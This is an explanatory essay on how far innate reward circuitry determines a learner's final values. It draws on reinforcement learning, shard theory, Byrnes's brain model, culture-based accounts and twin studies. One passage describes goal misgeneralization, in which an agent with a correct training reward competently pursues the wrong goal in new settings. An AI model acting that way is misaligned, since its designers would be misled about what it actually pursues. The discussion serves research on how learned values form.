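# How Much of a Learner's Final Values Does Its Built-in Reward Circuitry Determine?

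## The question and the terms it needs

Animals and many artificial agents learn by trial and error, which requires some way of scoring how things are going. For an artificial agent, a programmer writes the scoring rule. People and other animals seem to inherit one. From early in life, food, warmth and company feel good and pain feels bad, without anyone teaching this. Yet people grow up to care about much more particular things, such as a religion, a profession or keeping their word. Psychologists, neuroscientists, behaviour geneticists and machine-learning researchers have all encountered the question of how much the original scoring rule determines these later values.

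Suppose two children start life with an equally strong liking for approval. One grows up in a town where adults praise children for speaking their minds, even to their elders, and the other where adults praise deference. Each child does more of whatever brings praise, and by the age of twenty the first may sincerely prize candour and the second respect. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have passed on norms in this way, as reinforcement and punishment, since early in human history. Estrada, writing for the University of California, Santa Barbara, reports a related proposal by the psychologist Daniel Sznycer that pride is "an internal reward" for acts that make other people value us. If something like this is right, knowing that a child likes approval tells you almost nothing about whether the child will come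 to prize candour or deference, but also knowing which town the child grew up in tells you a good deal.

### How reinforcement learning works

Most of the vocabulary for this question comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies trial and error. A *state* is the situation the learner is in. In each state the learner takes an *action*, moves to a new state and receives a *reward*, a single number determined by the *reward function*. The learner's *policy* is how likely it is to take each action in each state. Learning means changing the policy to get more reward over the long run. No teacher supplies the right action, so the learner has to experiment, continually balancing repeating what has worked against testing what might work better.

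Many algorithms also keep a *value estimate* for each state, a forecast of the total reward still to come from there. A state that pays nothing can have a high value estimate because it leads to states that pay. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, gives a small example in which a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese. Write V(sound) for the mouse's forecast on hearing the sound, r for the reward the cheese brings, and V(cheese) for the forecast of anything further after that. The error in the forecast is

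δ = [r + V(cheese)] − V(sound)

and the new V(sound) is the old one plus δ. Suppose both forecasts start at 0 and r = 1. The first time round δ is 1, and V(sound) rises to 1. The second time δ is 1 − 1 = 0 and nothing changes, since the sound already predicts the cheese. If the cheese then fails to arrive, δ is −1 and the forecast drops back. (Working versions usually move the estimate only part of the way each time, and count distant rewards for less.)

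The word "value" has two meanings here. A value estimate is a forecast of reward, while a *final value*, which is what the two children differ in, is something a learner pursues for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, similarly distinguishes terminal goals, which are ends in themselves, from instrumental goals, which are means to an end. Both kinds of goal often produce the same behaviour in familiar surroundings. The candid twenty-year-old might value candour for its own sake, or she might value approval and have learned that candour gets it. To find out, one would have to move her to the deferential town and see whether she keeps speaking her mind when people disapprove.

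### Reward as a training signal

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward reinforces the thinking that led to it, and that it is a mistake to assume a reinforcement learner wants reward, though textbooks often describe reward as the agent's goal. For example, when someone out for pizza with friends takes a bite, the taste triggers reward. The brain then picks out the thoughts and decisions that led to the reward and makes them more likely in similar situations, a process called credit assignment. Those thoughts might include "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to see my friends", but they include thoughts about reward only if the person was having some.

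Turner argues that although training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, it won't necessarily produce agents that seek reward, because it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. Suppose an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then favours getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red things equally. Something other than the reward function has to determine which of these the agent comes to want.

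Turner offers an argument, not an experiment, and limits it to algorithms that adjust the policy directly from reward. He leaves open how a language model that has already learned from text would behave under the same training. He also grants that people care about reward to some extent. He thinks most people, offered the pleasure of pizza without the pizza or the pizza without the pleasure, would take the pleasure unless they were really hungry. So an agent can come to want reward, but the definition of reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that it will.

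De Font-Reaulx finds the same tension in theories of the human mind and calls it the puzzle of reward. Reward in us should be simple enough to be innate, since it has to start the learning, but it should also be what we ultimately want. If reward is the innate signal from food, sex and bodily harm, then science and love are merely means to getting more of that signal, which is hard to believe. If reward is instead the satisfaction of acquired goals, such as one's children flourishing, then we have to explain how we acquired those goals, and learning them would seem to require already having a goal. De Font-Reaulx proposes that two different things fill these roles. Reward signals are evidence about a further quantity that the mind tries to maximize, much as signals from the retina are evidence about distance. One can accept the separation while doubting that any such single quantity exists.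 A reward function, in the sense that matters for the two children, is the rule, fixed in advance, that turns what happens to a learner into the score that drives its learning, and it is distinct from what the learner comes to want.

### The brain's reward circuitry

In animals, the closest equivalent to a programmer's reward function seems to sit low in the brain. The magazine Asterisk presents an account by Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, in which the mostly hardwired hypothalamus and brainstem train the cortex, striatum and other regions. In this account, the rewards include play, exploration and social bonding as well as food and warmth. Some of the evidence comes from mice. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and push the animal to seek company. Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that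 a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if those regions held many separate innate rules. The 2023 finding also fits other explanations, since the same regions run reflexes that have nothing to do with training the rest of the brain.

Dopamine, a chemical messenger that certain midbrain neurons release, is the leading candidate for the training signal. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, trace the idea to recordings from macaques by Schultz, Dayan and Montague in the 1990s. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons they recorded fired more at an unexpected reward, kept their usual rate at a fully expected one, and fired less when an expected reward did not come. These responses match the mouse's δ values of 1, 0 and −1. Later work tested whether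 this signal causes learning. A rat that has learned that one cue predicts a reward normally learns nothing about a second cue presented alongside it, because there is no prediction error to learn from. When Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate the rats' dopamine neurons, the animals did learn about the second cue.

Still, "the brain is a reinforcement learner" is a model, and it has critics. Dudhabhate and Costa themselves stress that dopamine neurons projecting to different regions behave differently, and that many don't seem to signal reward errors. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* points to dopamine signals that track things with no reward value, such as the sensory properties of a stimulus. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*,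 describe dopamine activity that drives learning from errors in predicting actions. Perhaps only some of the brain's training signals are scores in the reinforcement-learning sense.

Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain routinely puts a number on each option before choosing. They think it may learn policies directly, and cite an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues. People learned which of two options won more often and which of two other options lost less often. When they then had to choose between the worse option of the winning pair and the better option of the losing pair, they tended to pick the one from the losing pair. A learner that stored values would not do that, but one that stored only which option to pick in each pair would. This criticism doesn't rule out a reward function, because an algorithm that learns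 policies directly still needs reward to adjust the policy.

Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, note that nothing in nature awards points as a video game does. The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace are sensations, and the animal has to work out what they are worth. They propose that it compares its internal state with a desired one, called a setpoint, and that the reward for an action is how much it narrows the gap. For a thirsty monkey working for water, this is equivalent to the volume of water. They then suggest that people form new setpoints as they learn, for things like financial stability or moral worth. If they are right, some of the setpoints that determine an adult's rewards are learned, and only those present at the start belong to a reward function fixed in advance.

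### Four inputs to final values

Write F for a learner's final values. They depend on four things:

F = f(R, E, L, c)

R is the reward function. E is the environment, which is everything the learner meets while learning, including other people. L is the learner's architecture and starting state, and c is chance. The two towns illustrate the effect of E. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) illustrates the effect of L. In the experiments, artificial agents were trained to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then tested on which of two unfamiliar objects they went for. Shape tended to guide the agents more than colour, though the reward for reaching the object favoured neither. This is an example of an *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency to pick up some patterns more readily than others that fit the experience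 equally well. Values from an earlier stage of training also survived a later one, so the learner's starting state matters as well.

Hayden and Niv give an example of how chance can shape a learner's preferences. Four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner of the kind they favour may end up always taking the third action or always taking the fourth, and both are optimal. Two copies of the same learner, with the same reward function and the same options, could settle on different preferences because of a few chance events early in learning.

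Drawing the line between R and E takes some care. In Brown and Young's simplest mazes, the rewarded object was the only object. An agent trained on red crosses and one trained on blue rings could therefore be described as having different reward functions, or as having the same one ("reach the object") in different mazes. For the children, it makes sense to draw the line at what each child is born with, so the liking for praise belongs to R and what people praise belongs to E.

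In people, the inputs are also not independent. Genes affect both R and L. A learner's actions change what it meets next. For example, a bold child seeks out arguments that a timid child never has, so E depends partly on the child's own behaviour. The four contributions don't simply add up either, so asking what percentage of someone's love of candour is due to the reward function is, in general, like asking what percentage of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

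### Three meanings of "determine"

People who say that innate reward determines our values may mean different things. The strongest claim is that the reward function fixes the values whatever the environment. The two children, if such children exist, are a counterexample for candour and deference. The claim is more plausible for broad concerns like avoiding pain or having company. A weaker claim, about where values originate, can easily be mistaken for the strong one. Byrnes, in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, holds that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come "directly or indirectly" from an innate reward function. That could be true of both children even if the reward function alone didn't decide which of them would prize candour.

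Another claim, this time about a population, is that differences in reward functions explain differences in values. If a hundred children in the candid town vary in how much they like approval, and those who like it most become the most outspoken, differences in R could explain every difference in their values, even though they all learned to value candor from the town. If some of them grew up in the other town instead, E would account for a large part of the variation, with no change in anyone's brain at birth. Heritability is a similar measure, but for genes instead of reward functions. It is the share of the differences between people in one population that goes with genetic differences.

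Another version of the claim is that the reward function predicts the values once one knows the environment. The two children fit this version. Theorems show that, under certain conditions, a reinforcement-learning algorithm must end up with a policy that earns as much reward as its environment allows. Turner points out that these conditions include exploring everything, so if some drug on the other side of the world would be enormously rewarding, the learner eventually travels there and takes it. Real learners don't explore everything, and an agent that insisted on trying every action once would soon die. Even a policy that is optimal in the training environment may not settle what the agent wants. The agent whose goal was always the only red object earns full reward whether it wants the goal or wants red things, and the difference appears only when someone puts a red object somewhere else.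 Researchers call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent with a correct training reward competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations.

### Two clean experiments

One way to test whether the reward function fixes a learner's final values in every environment is to change the environment while keeping the reward function and the learner the same. If the final values change by more than chance would produce, the claim is false. If they don't, the result supports the claim only for the environments tested, which may be similar to one another. The reverse experiment, which changes the reward function and keeps the environment the same, shows how much the reward function matters in that environment, but the result may not apply to others. To test whether the reward function and environment together predict the final values, researchers have to record a forecast before they look at the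 outcome.

Machine-learning researchers can run both designs almost perfectly, since they can copy a learner exactly and repeat the training with different random numbers to see what chance contributes. Biologists come close to the fixed-reward design when they give young animals with the same innate drive different things to attach it to. Comparisons between societies, and between migrants and the people they left behind, approximate this design in humans, assuming the groups differ little in their reward circuitry. The comparison with migrants is weaker because migrants choose to leave.

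Researchers can't swap one child's hypothalamus for another's, so for people the fixed-environment design exists only in rough form. Twin studies compare identical twins with fraternal twins, who also grow up in one home but are less alike genetically. Adoption studies look at unrelated children in the same family and at biological relatives in different families. Genes vary in both kinds of study, and they affect far more than the reward function. A gene that made a child taller or quicker to read could change how adults treat the child, and so change the child's values, even if the child's liking for approval stayed the same.

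## How innate reward could become adult values

Newborns like sugar and warmth, and as adults they care about old friends and party politics. Since 2022, AI safety researchers have offered three accounts of how this change happens. In Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's *shard theory*, reward strengthens whatever thoughts came before it, and values build up from there. Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a large part that learns and a small part that supplies the reward. Beren Millidge argues that language and culture do most of the shaping. All three assume that the brain does some reinforcement learning and that the cortex has to learn most of what it contains. They differ on how much a different upbringing would change a person's values.

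### Shard theory

Pope and Turner use the word "value" broadly, for any influence on a person's decisions that certain situations trigger, including a weakness for doughnuts. A *shard* is a group of such influences formed by similar past rewards. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of someone whose reward circuitry fires when a friend smiles. The reward strengthens thoughts such as deciding to see the friend or tell a joke, and after enough smiles the person develops a lasting inclination to seek out the friend.

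The theory makes three assumptions about the brain. First, genes lay out the large-scale plan of the cortex, but its fine wiring starts out more or less random. Second, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and corrects its mistakes, which builds a *world model*, an internal picture of where things are and what leads to what. Third, the brain also does reinforcement learning, using a genetically hard-coded reward system in the brainstem and midbrain.

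Pope and Turner's main illustration is an infant who comes to like juice. Suppose her genes build a circuit that releases reward when she is hungry and her taste buds detect sugar. At first she has almost no world model, so she can learn only reflexes. She happens to pick up a pouch of apple juice and sips, the circuit fires, and the reward strengthens whatever had just moved her arm. After some repetitions she has learned a rule like "if there's a pouch in the middle of my view, reach for it". She can't respond to a pouch behind her, because nothing in her brain represents it yet.

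Later she has a rough world model that includes the juice behind her. One day she happens to turn round and see the pouch, which triggers the old reflex and gets her the juice. This time the reward also strengthens turning round when there is juice behind her. She learns longer sequences in the same way, and eventually she can plan crudely, predicting where a movement will lead and favouring the ones that lead to juice. Other shards are forming at the same time, perhaps one around a friendly adult across the room. If she kept turning back and forth between the juice and the adult, she would get neither, so learning favours settling on one plan. Pope and Turner picture the shards as bidding for and against plans, with the juice shard bidding for plans that end in juice.

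As in Turner's pizza example, the thoughts that led to the reward weren't about reward, so the reward didn't strengthen a goal of doing whatever makes the sugar circuit fire. If someone offers the grown woman a wire in her brain that stimulates the circuit directly, she can foresee that she would drink less juice with the wire in, and because she likes juice, that gives her a reason to refuse. Pope and Turner grant that people can also come to value pleasant experiences for their own sake, but they doubt that anyone, even a self-proclaimed hedonist, values nothing else.

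If this is right, the reward function alone determines rather little about adult values. An infant with the same sugar circuit whose parents gave her mangoes and never juice would grow up with a mango shard. The theory also predicts that a value will mostly affect behavior in situations like those where reward built it up. Pope and Turner use this to explain why most people would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, while few would donate the price of the shoes to save a child far away. In their account, people were rewarded for helping children face to face, perhaps by an innate circuit that responds to smiles. By the same reasoning, a child whose rewards for helping came mostly through letters and video calls should grow up less partial to people nearby. The theory could also be tested on patience. Children whose parents always kept their promises were rewarded for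 acting on those promises, so as adults they should be more willing to wait for a larger sum of money.

Accounts of how the brain selects what to strengthen are largely guesswork. An overview titled *Shard Theory* (2022) suggests a crude rule in which the brain strengthens everything that was running in the last 30 seconds but wasn't running just before that. This would also strengthen a lot of irrelevant activity. Random twitches would fade because they don't reliably lead to reward, but anything the learner can represent that reliably accompanies reward should keep some influence on its behaviour. *Shard Theory* therefore predicts that a learner ends up with many partial values. Rival views predict that it picks up a single proxy goal at random, or that it comes to want reward itself.

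Shard theory rules out some behaviour. Pope and Turner point out that nobody becomes timid around tall sunflowers, and that nothing in people's history of rewards would make them so. But they support the theory mostly by explaining familiar behaviour after the fact, and some behaviour is hard for them to explain. They don't know how the brain comes to punish someone for sending an embarrassing text while drunk, since no innate circuit can detect text messages. While writing, they also found an experiment on sunk costs in pigeons that seemed to contradict the theory. *Shard Theory* raises another difficulty. People get better with age at working out which past actions were mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and without fresh punishment, but a crude innate rule for assigning credit shouldn't improve with wisdom. The overview concedes that the theory will probably not work out, but says the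 rival accounts are no better supported.

### Can genes attach fear to the idea of death?

In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Turner argues that genes are very unlikely to attach reward directly to the things adults care about. On this view, for example, natural selection is very unlikely to have produced a circuit that detects when a person is thinking about death and makes the thought frightening. If genes could attach reward this directly, shard theory would have much less to explain.

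He compares the genome to a programmer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will learn a concept of trees during training, but nobody knows beforehand which of its internal connections will encode that concept, so the programmer can't write code that finds it and attaches reward to it. The same problem applies to genes. People learn the concept of death, probably in the cortex, and if the cortex's fine wiring starts out random, the concept won't form in a predictable place. Even the general area that handles language varies from person to person.

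By the same reasoning, no innate circuit can detect that you are thinking about your family, that you suspect someone of scamming you, or that you regard someone as higher in status. Genes can connect circuits to the senses, because nerve cells from the eye arrive in predictable places. Turner therefore has no objection to an innate circuit that takes signals from the retina, responds to something like a cute face and releases reward. He also does not deny that genes influence what people think about death, since genes help to build the whole adult brain, much as a programmer's choice of algorithm and data shapes a trained network.

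One objection is that concepts may form in roughly the same place in everyone, since most people learn to detect edges, then shapes, then people, and each step builds on the last. Turner replies that the brains of people blind from birth divide up the work very differently. A circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in their brains, so they would lack whatever concern for others the circuit produces. He assumes that they don't lack it. This is a good argument that such a circuit isn't *necessary* for caring about people, but it could still contribute in sighted people, alongside other causes of that concern.

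Turner initially put the chance of a genetic workaround below 4 per cent. He raised it to about 8 per cent after a conversation with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, then lowered it to 3 per cent after reading about an old dispute over instinct. In that dispute, Konrad Lorenz called the pecking of newly hatched chicks innate, and his critic Lehrman cited research by Kuo that traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg.

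Jan Kulveit, who also works on AI safety, thinks the argument in Turner's essay overlooks what came before the cortex. Even organisms with no neurons look for food and avoid danger, he points out, so genes had built circuits for pursuing such goals long before there was a cortex to search for concepts. Those old circuits change the state of the body. The cortex senses these changes through *interoception*, the sensing of one's own body, and learns to predict them, as it learns to predict everything else. When you see a dangerous-looking person with a weapon, the old circuits set off the chemistry of fear, and your brain, in learning to predict that reaction, links the fear to its picture of the scene. From then on, merely thinking of such a person can bring on the fear, and you plan to avoid the situation. Hunger works similarly, in Kulveit's view. Genes fix "not hungry" as the state to aim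 for, and the brain learns what it needs to know about food to reach that state.

Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, and that genes may have more access than he had supposed. But he asked for evidence that the access extends to abstract concepts. Kulveit's examples provide little, if any, because an armed stranger and an empty stomach are both fairly concrete things for the old circuits to respond to. Turner also couldn't see how bodily signals would make love of family easier to specify, though he already thought it was one of the easier cases because one's family is usually within sight.

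Another reply in the same discussion proposes that a simple innate detector only has to be roughly right for a while. A young chick follows large moving things that stay close by, which are nearly always its parents. By the time it has learned to recognise them, it no longer needs the crude detector. Turner and Pope accept this but don't count it as an exception, because the detector works on what the chick sees. A third commenter brought up the fear of snakes and spiders, which researchers once thought was hardwired. According to the commenter, newer work suggests that people innately tend to *notice* such shapes, which makes them more likely to learn the fear. That would be an inductive bias and wouldn't involve a special reward.

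Kulveit and Turner both think that genes steer people towards certain concepts indirectly, through the senses and the body, but they disagree about how reliably this happens. If the brain ties learned concepts to old bodily goals almost automatically, as Kulveit thinks, children with very different upbringings should still grow up to fear death and love their families. If the ties depend more on the particular sequence of rewards a child receives, unusual childhoods should more often produce adults who do neither. Neither Kulveit nor Turner offered data on how upbringing affects these values.

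### Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes describes the brain similarly but in more anatomical detail. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, a chapter of his series revised in January 2026, he proposes that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume *learns from scratch*. This *learning subsystem* includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. Its output is at first no more useful to the animal than chance, like that of a neural network with random weights, and improves only with experience. The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the *steering subsystem*. It works from birth, runs many behaviours on its own, and sends reward and other training signals to the learning subsystem.

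A dark blob that expands in the upper part of a mouse's view often means a diving bird. The mouse can't safely learn this by trial and error. Genes also couldn't connect the escape response to the visual cortex, for the reason Turner gives, since nobody can predict which cells there will come to represent such a blob. Mice have a separate detector in the brainstem that connects directly to a circuit for running away. Byrnes thinks the need for such detectors is why the brain processes sights, tastes and smells twice, once in each subsystem.

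A brain that learns from scratch still has innate learning algorithms and innate large-scale wiring, so it isn't the blank slate of the nature–nurture debate. What an animal learns from scratch may be quite predictable from its genes. Byrnes imagines a bird that can tell a good song from a bad one at birth but doesn't know how to sing. It experiments until it produces the song that its brainstem rewards, and every bird of its species could arrive at much the same song that way. If human reward circuitry were that specific, you could predict a great deal about the adult from the reward function, however little the cortex contained at birth.

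Byrnes thinks innate rewards are quite specific and differ between species. As a deliberately oversimplified example, he suggests that a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts in autumn while a person's rewards gaining status. But the steering subsystem has no concept of grades, debt or soy sauce. It can only reward thoughts, and to a first approximation the credit goes to whatever thought is active at the time. Someone who bites into a cake comes to like the idea of eating that cake. Someone who is pleasantly surprised to win a prize may, with the same reward function, end up with a higher opinion of hard work or of their lucky underwear, depending on which they were thinking about.

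People's reward functions also differ. A reader suggested to Byrnes that much of the variation in personality comes from different weights on the innate rewards. Byrnes strongly agreed, but said the relationship is probably complicated. He said there might be about twenty innate dimensions, which combine so that two people can both be extraverts for different reasons. On this account, a change of upbringing should affect *what* people attach their values to more than it affects their general temperament. For example, a child with a strong drive for status might grow up to compete over scripture in a monastery or over bonuses in a bank.

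The steering subsystem can itself change with experience, which makes values harder to predict from innate reward. A mouse that keeps winning fights becomes more aggressive because its hypothalamus changes, and a rat that repeatedly runs dangerously short of salt develops a stronger baseline appetite for it. The rules for these changes are innate, so they still belong to a reward function fixed in advance, but measuring only an animal's drives at birth would not be enough to predict its drives as an adult.

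The evidence for Byrnes's division is suggestive. He cites Blumberg and Adolph (2023), who claim that the cortex doesn't control a newborn's eyes, face, head or limbs, and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. Experiments on babies are hard to interpret, though. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, since flashing lights and bursts of music also make them stick out their tongues. Even a three-month-old has had some 4 million waking seconds to learn. Byrnes also argues that the cortex is built in much the same way throughout, although different areas handle vision, language and planning. One would expect this if a single kind of learning algorithm received different inputs.

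Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, find support for the division in the maps that showed how many of the mouse brain's cell types are in the steering regions. Larger learning regions have far more neurons but hardly more *types* of neuron, whereas in the steering regions the number of types rises steeply with the number of neurons. They liken the first pattern to adding weights to a neural network and the second to writing special-purpose code. Swallowing, for example, requires precise timing across dozens of muscles and constant adjustment to breathing. They also review experiments in which stimulating particular cells in rodents brought on thirst or nausea, and cases in which stimulating the steering regions in people produced shame or despair. But Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems, so their paper shows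 that the cell data fit his division, which is weaker evidence than an independent discovery would be.

Animals' abilities at birth somewhat challenge the hypothesis. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours* cites spiders that spin webs and whales that swim soon after birth, and notes that the genome can hold only a small fraction of the information in the brain's connections. Byrnes has to attribute such unlearned abilities to the steering subsystem. He allows for minor exceptions, but he would be wrong if researchers kept finding useful behaviour that the cortex controlled without having learned it.

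The same shortage of room also affects how much innate reward can specify. In a discussion of *The heritability of human values*, Geoffrey Miller's behaviour-genetic critique of shard theory, one participant guessed that describing our innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. The gap doesn't prove that upbringing makes the difference, because the missing detail could come from surroundings that everyone shares. Chen and Macosko mention the chess program AlphaZero, which develops intricate strategies from a reward function that consists of little more than +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The rules of chess supply the missing detail, and they are the same in every game. How much people's values vary depends partly on whether their surroundings are as constant as those rules.

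### Learning from other people

In the juice example, reward comes first and the value develops from it. But people also acquire goals from what others tell them. A person reaching for a carton of juice in the office fridge may stop after remembering that it belongs to a colleague. Critics of shard theory object that it describes conditioning well but neglects these *top-down* influences, in which beliefs and plans direct what a person attends to, and therefore what the person learns.

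Neuroscientists similarly distinguish attention captured by something in the surroundings from attention that a person directs towards a goal. Reward clearly affects the first kind. Anderson and colleagues (2016) had people search for coloured circles, some of which earned them money. The colours that had earned money kept capturing people's attention, and did so more in people who released more dopamine. Shard theory predicts this effect. It explains less about where a person's long-term goals come from, and children learn much of what goes into those goals by imitating and listening to others. Conditioning can also work without any concept. Someone may reach for juice out of habit without ever having thought that they like it, so reward won't necessarily lead them to form a value about juice.

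Pope and Turner acknowledge that they left out imitation, culture and moral reflection. They could reply that listening to other people is itself a habit that reward has strengthened. When a reader asked how simple reward circuitry could produce romantic jealousy, Turner said he didn't know, but guessed that culture might supply the idea and that rewards and punishments might then turn it into a lasting influence. Turner's guess seems reasonable, but if culture supplies the ideas, a complete record of someone's rewards wouldn't be enough to predict their values, because one would also need to know what they had heard.

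Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, goes much further in this direction. He thinks human values are mostly concepts that people learn through language, such as justice or loyalty. In his view, the cortex learns these concepts roughly as a language model does, by predicting large amounts of language, and each gets its meaning from its associations with the others. Those associations come from culture and personal history. Reward mainly marks the concepts as good or bad. The concepts then affect behaviour partly through links with innate reward and partly because people copy conduct that others approve of. Millidge compares the prefrontal cortex, which handles planning, to a controller that learns to prompt a language model and keeps it working towards a goal over many steps.

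Millidge gives reward such a small role because he thinks innate rewards are powerful but leave most of life unregulated. Hunger and thirst dominate a person's decisions while they last. Someone with enough to eat and a place to live gets little guidance from innate rewards, yet still has to decide what to do all day. He thinks goals from language and culture guide those decisions. He adds that people sometimes change their values dramatically after a conversation or a book, although their innate rewards have not changed.

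Neither point is decisive. Byrnes counts social drives among the innate rewards, and a well-fed person still wants company and respect. A book that changes someone's values may do so by convincing them that something they already cared about, such as sparing others pain, requires them to act differently. Millidge describes much of his account as speculative and almost certainly wrong in many respects, but it does make a distinctive prediction about upbringing. Moving a child to another culture should change her values a great deal, and far more than moving her to another household in the same culture, where people use the same words and tell much the same stories. Innate reward should also predict people's values better where food is scarce than where it is plentiful.

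### What the accounts predict

Twin studies don't easily distinguish between the accounts, because each can explain why opinions run in families without assuming that genes encode opinions. Turner points out that mathematical ability is probably heritable, although genes are unlikely to hard-code mathematics; they may instead affect how well certain brain regions learn. Adoption studies are more informative, but even a finding that parents have little influence wouldn't refute shard theory, because two children in one home can have quite different histories of reward. Byrnes has a different explanation for weak effects of upbringing.

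Comparisons between societies should do more to distinguish Byrnes's account from Millidge's. If Byrnes is right, people everywhere should have the same broad concerns but attach them to different things, whereas Millidge's account allows even the broad concerns to vary with the concepts available. Artificial agents offer the cleanest test of shard theory because researchers can keep the reward fixed. Language models, at least, are a poor test of Byrnes's account because he thinks they differ too much from brains.

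Most of the entries below are inferences from the mechanisms, and the mechanisms' proponents may not accept every one. None of the accounts is precise enough to predict how large the effects should be.

| Case | Shard theory (Pope and Turner) | Learning and steering subsystems (Byrnes) | Concepts from culture (Millidge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical twins, compared with fraternal twins | More alike, because they share reward circuitry and tend to meet similar rewards. Particular values differ where their experiences did. | More alike, above all in temperament, because they put similar weights on the innate rewards. | More alike in which concepts they feel strongly about. Little difference in the concepts themselves, since both kinds of twins grow up in one culture. |
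| Adoptees | Resemble their adoptive parents to the extent that those parents controlled which behaviour brought reward. | Resemble their biological relatives in temperament, and take customs and beliefs from the people around them. | Take on the values of the society that raises them. Which household they join within it matters much less. |
| Different societies | Values differ wherever different conduct brings reward, and agree where people's early experiences are similar. | The same broad concerns, such as status and company, attach to different things. | Large differences, including in which values people have a concept for. |
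| Artificial agents | With one reward function, different training environments produce different mixtures of values, each strongest in situations like those in training. | Changing the reward function redirects the same learning algorithm. With the reward fixed, values depend on which thoughts were active when reward arrived. | For agents that learned from text, the text shapes the available values and reward selects among them. The account says little about agents without language. |

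## Twin studies of political and moral attitudes

Twin researchers have measured how much more similar identical twins' values are than fraternal twins', mostly with questions about politics and sometimes about morality. Questionnaire answers are only a rough guide to final values, because people can agree with a statement without giving anything up for it.

### The A, C and E model

Identical, or *monozygotic* (MZ), twins develop from one fertilised egg and have the same genes. Fraternal, or *dizygotic* (DZ), twins develop from two eggs and, like ordinary siblings, share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Twins of both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins agree more than fraternal twins do, their greater genetic similarity is the obvious explanation.

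The classical twin model splits a trait's variance (how widely people's scores spread around the average) into three shares that add up to 1. A is the share associated with *additive* genetic differences, those whose effects simply add up, and is the model's estimate of heritability. C is the share due to the shared, or common, environment. E is the share due to the non-shared environment, which includes chance and measurement error.

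The correlation between twins equals the part of the variance that they have in common. Identical twins have all of A and all of C in common, while fraternal twins have half of A and all of C:

rMZ = A + C

rDZ = A/2 + C

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves A/2, so

A = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

C = rMZ − A = 2rDZ − rMZ

E = 1 − rMZ

Suppose identical twins' answers correlate at 0.58 and fraternal twins' at 0.38. Then the genetic share of the variance is A = 2 × (0.58 − 0.38) = 0.40, the shared-environment share is C = 2 × 0.38 − 0.58 = 0.18, and the remainder is E = 1 − 0.58 = 0.42. These shares are the average estimates for political attitudes that the political scientist Peter Hatemi and colleagues reached in 2014 by pooling nine studies. ScienceNordic reports that the sample contained more than 12,000 twin pairs from Australia, Hungary, Denmark, Sweden and the United States, surveyed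 over four decades.

Identical twins can still disagree substantially when their scores correlate at 0.58. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical gap between identical twins is √(1 − 0.58), or about 65 per cent, of the typical gap between two strangers from the same population. For fraternal twins it is 79 per cent. Identical twins presumably start life with the same reward function, so a forecast of their politics based on that function alone would be the same for both. Part of the gap is measurement error, though, because people answer the same question differently on different days.

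The three shares also describe differences between people, not the average attitude. If everyone in Denmark became more liberal by the same amount, the twin correlations and A, C and E would stay the same.

### Estimates for political attitudes

Alford, Funk and Hibbing (2005) brought the twin method to political science in *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?*, when most of the field wasn't considering genes. They analysed a large American sample, the Virginia 30,000, and added findings from Australian twins. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Voting Your Genes*, nearly 4,500 pairs reacted to 28 short terms such as "school prayer". Alford and his colleagues concluded that genes matter a good deal for attitudes and general ideology, but only modestly for which party people identify with. Perhaps children pick up loyalty to a party much as they do to a football team, while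 a general leaning to the left or right depends more on temperament.

Heritability estimates for general conservatism vary. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* lists several based on versions of the Wilson–Patterson questionnaire. In a large Australian sample, identical twins' scores correlated at 0.60 among men and 0.64 among women. An analysis of the Virginia data put heritability at 0.65 for men and 0.45 for women. Men and women in Virginia grow up with much the same politics, so a gap of that size is a reason not to treat any single figure as a constant of human nature.

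Other researchers have studied two attitudes that predict prejudice. *Right-wing authoritarianism* is a preference for obedience, convention and collective security, and *social dominance orientation* is a preference for a society in which some groups rank above others. Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025) review earlier estimates in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*. For authoritarianism, studies including Funk and colleagues (2013) attribute 30 to 50 per cent of the variance to genes and 10 to 30 per cent to the environment that twins share. For social dominance orientation, the averages are about 30 per cent for genes and 10 per cent for shared environment.

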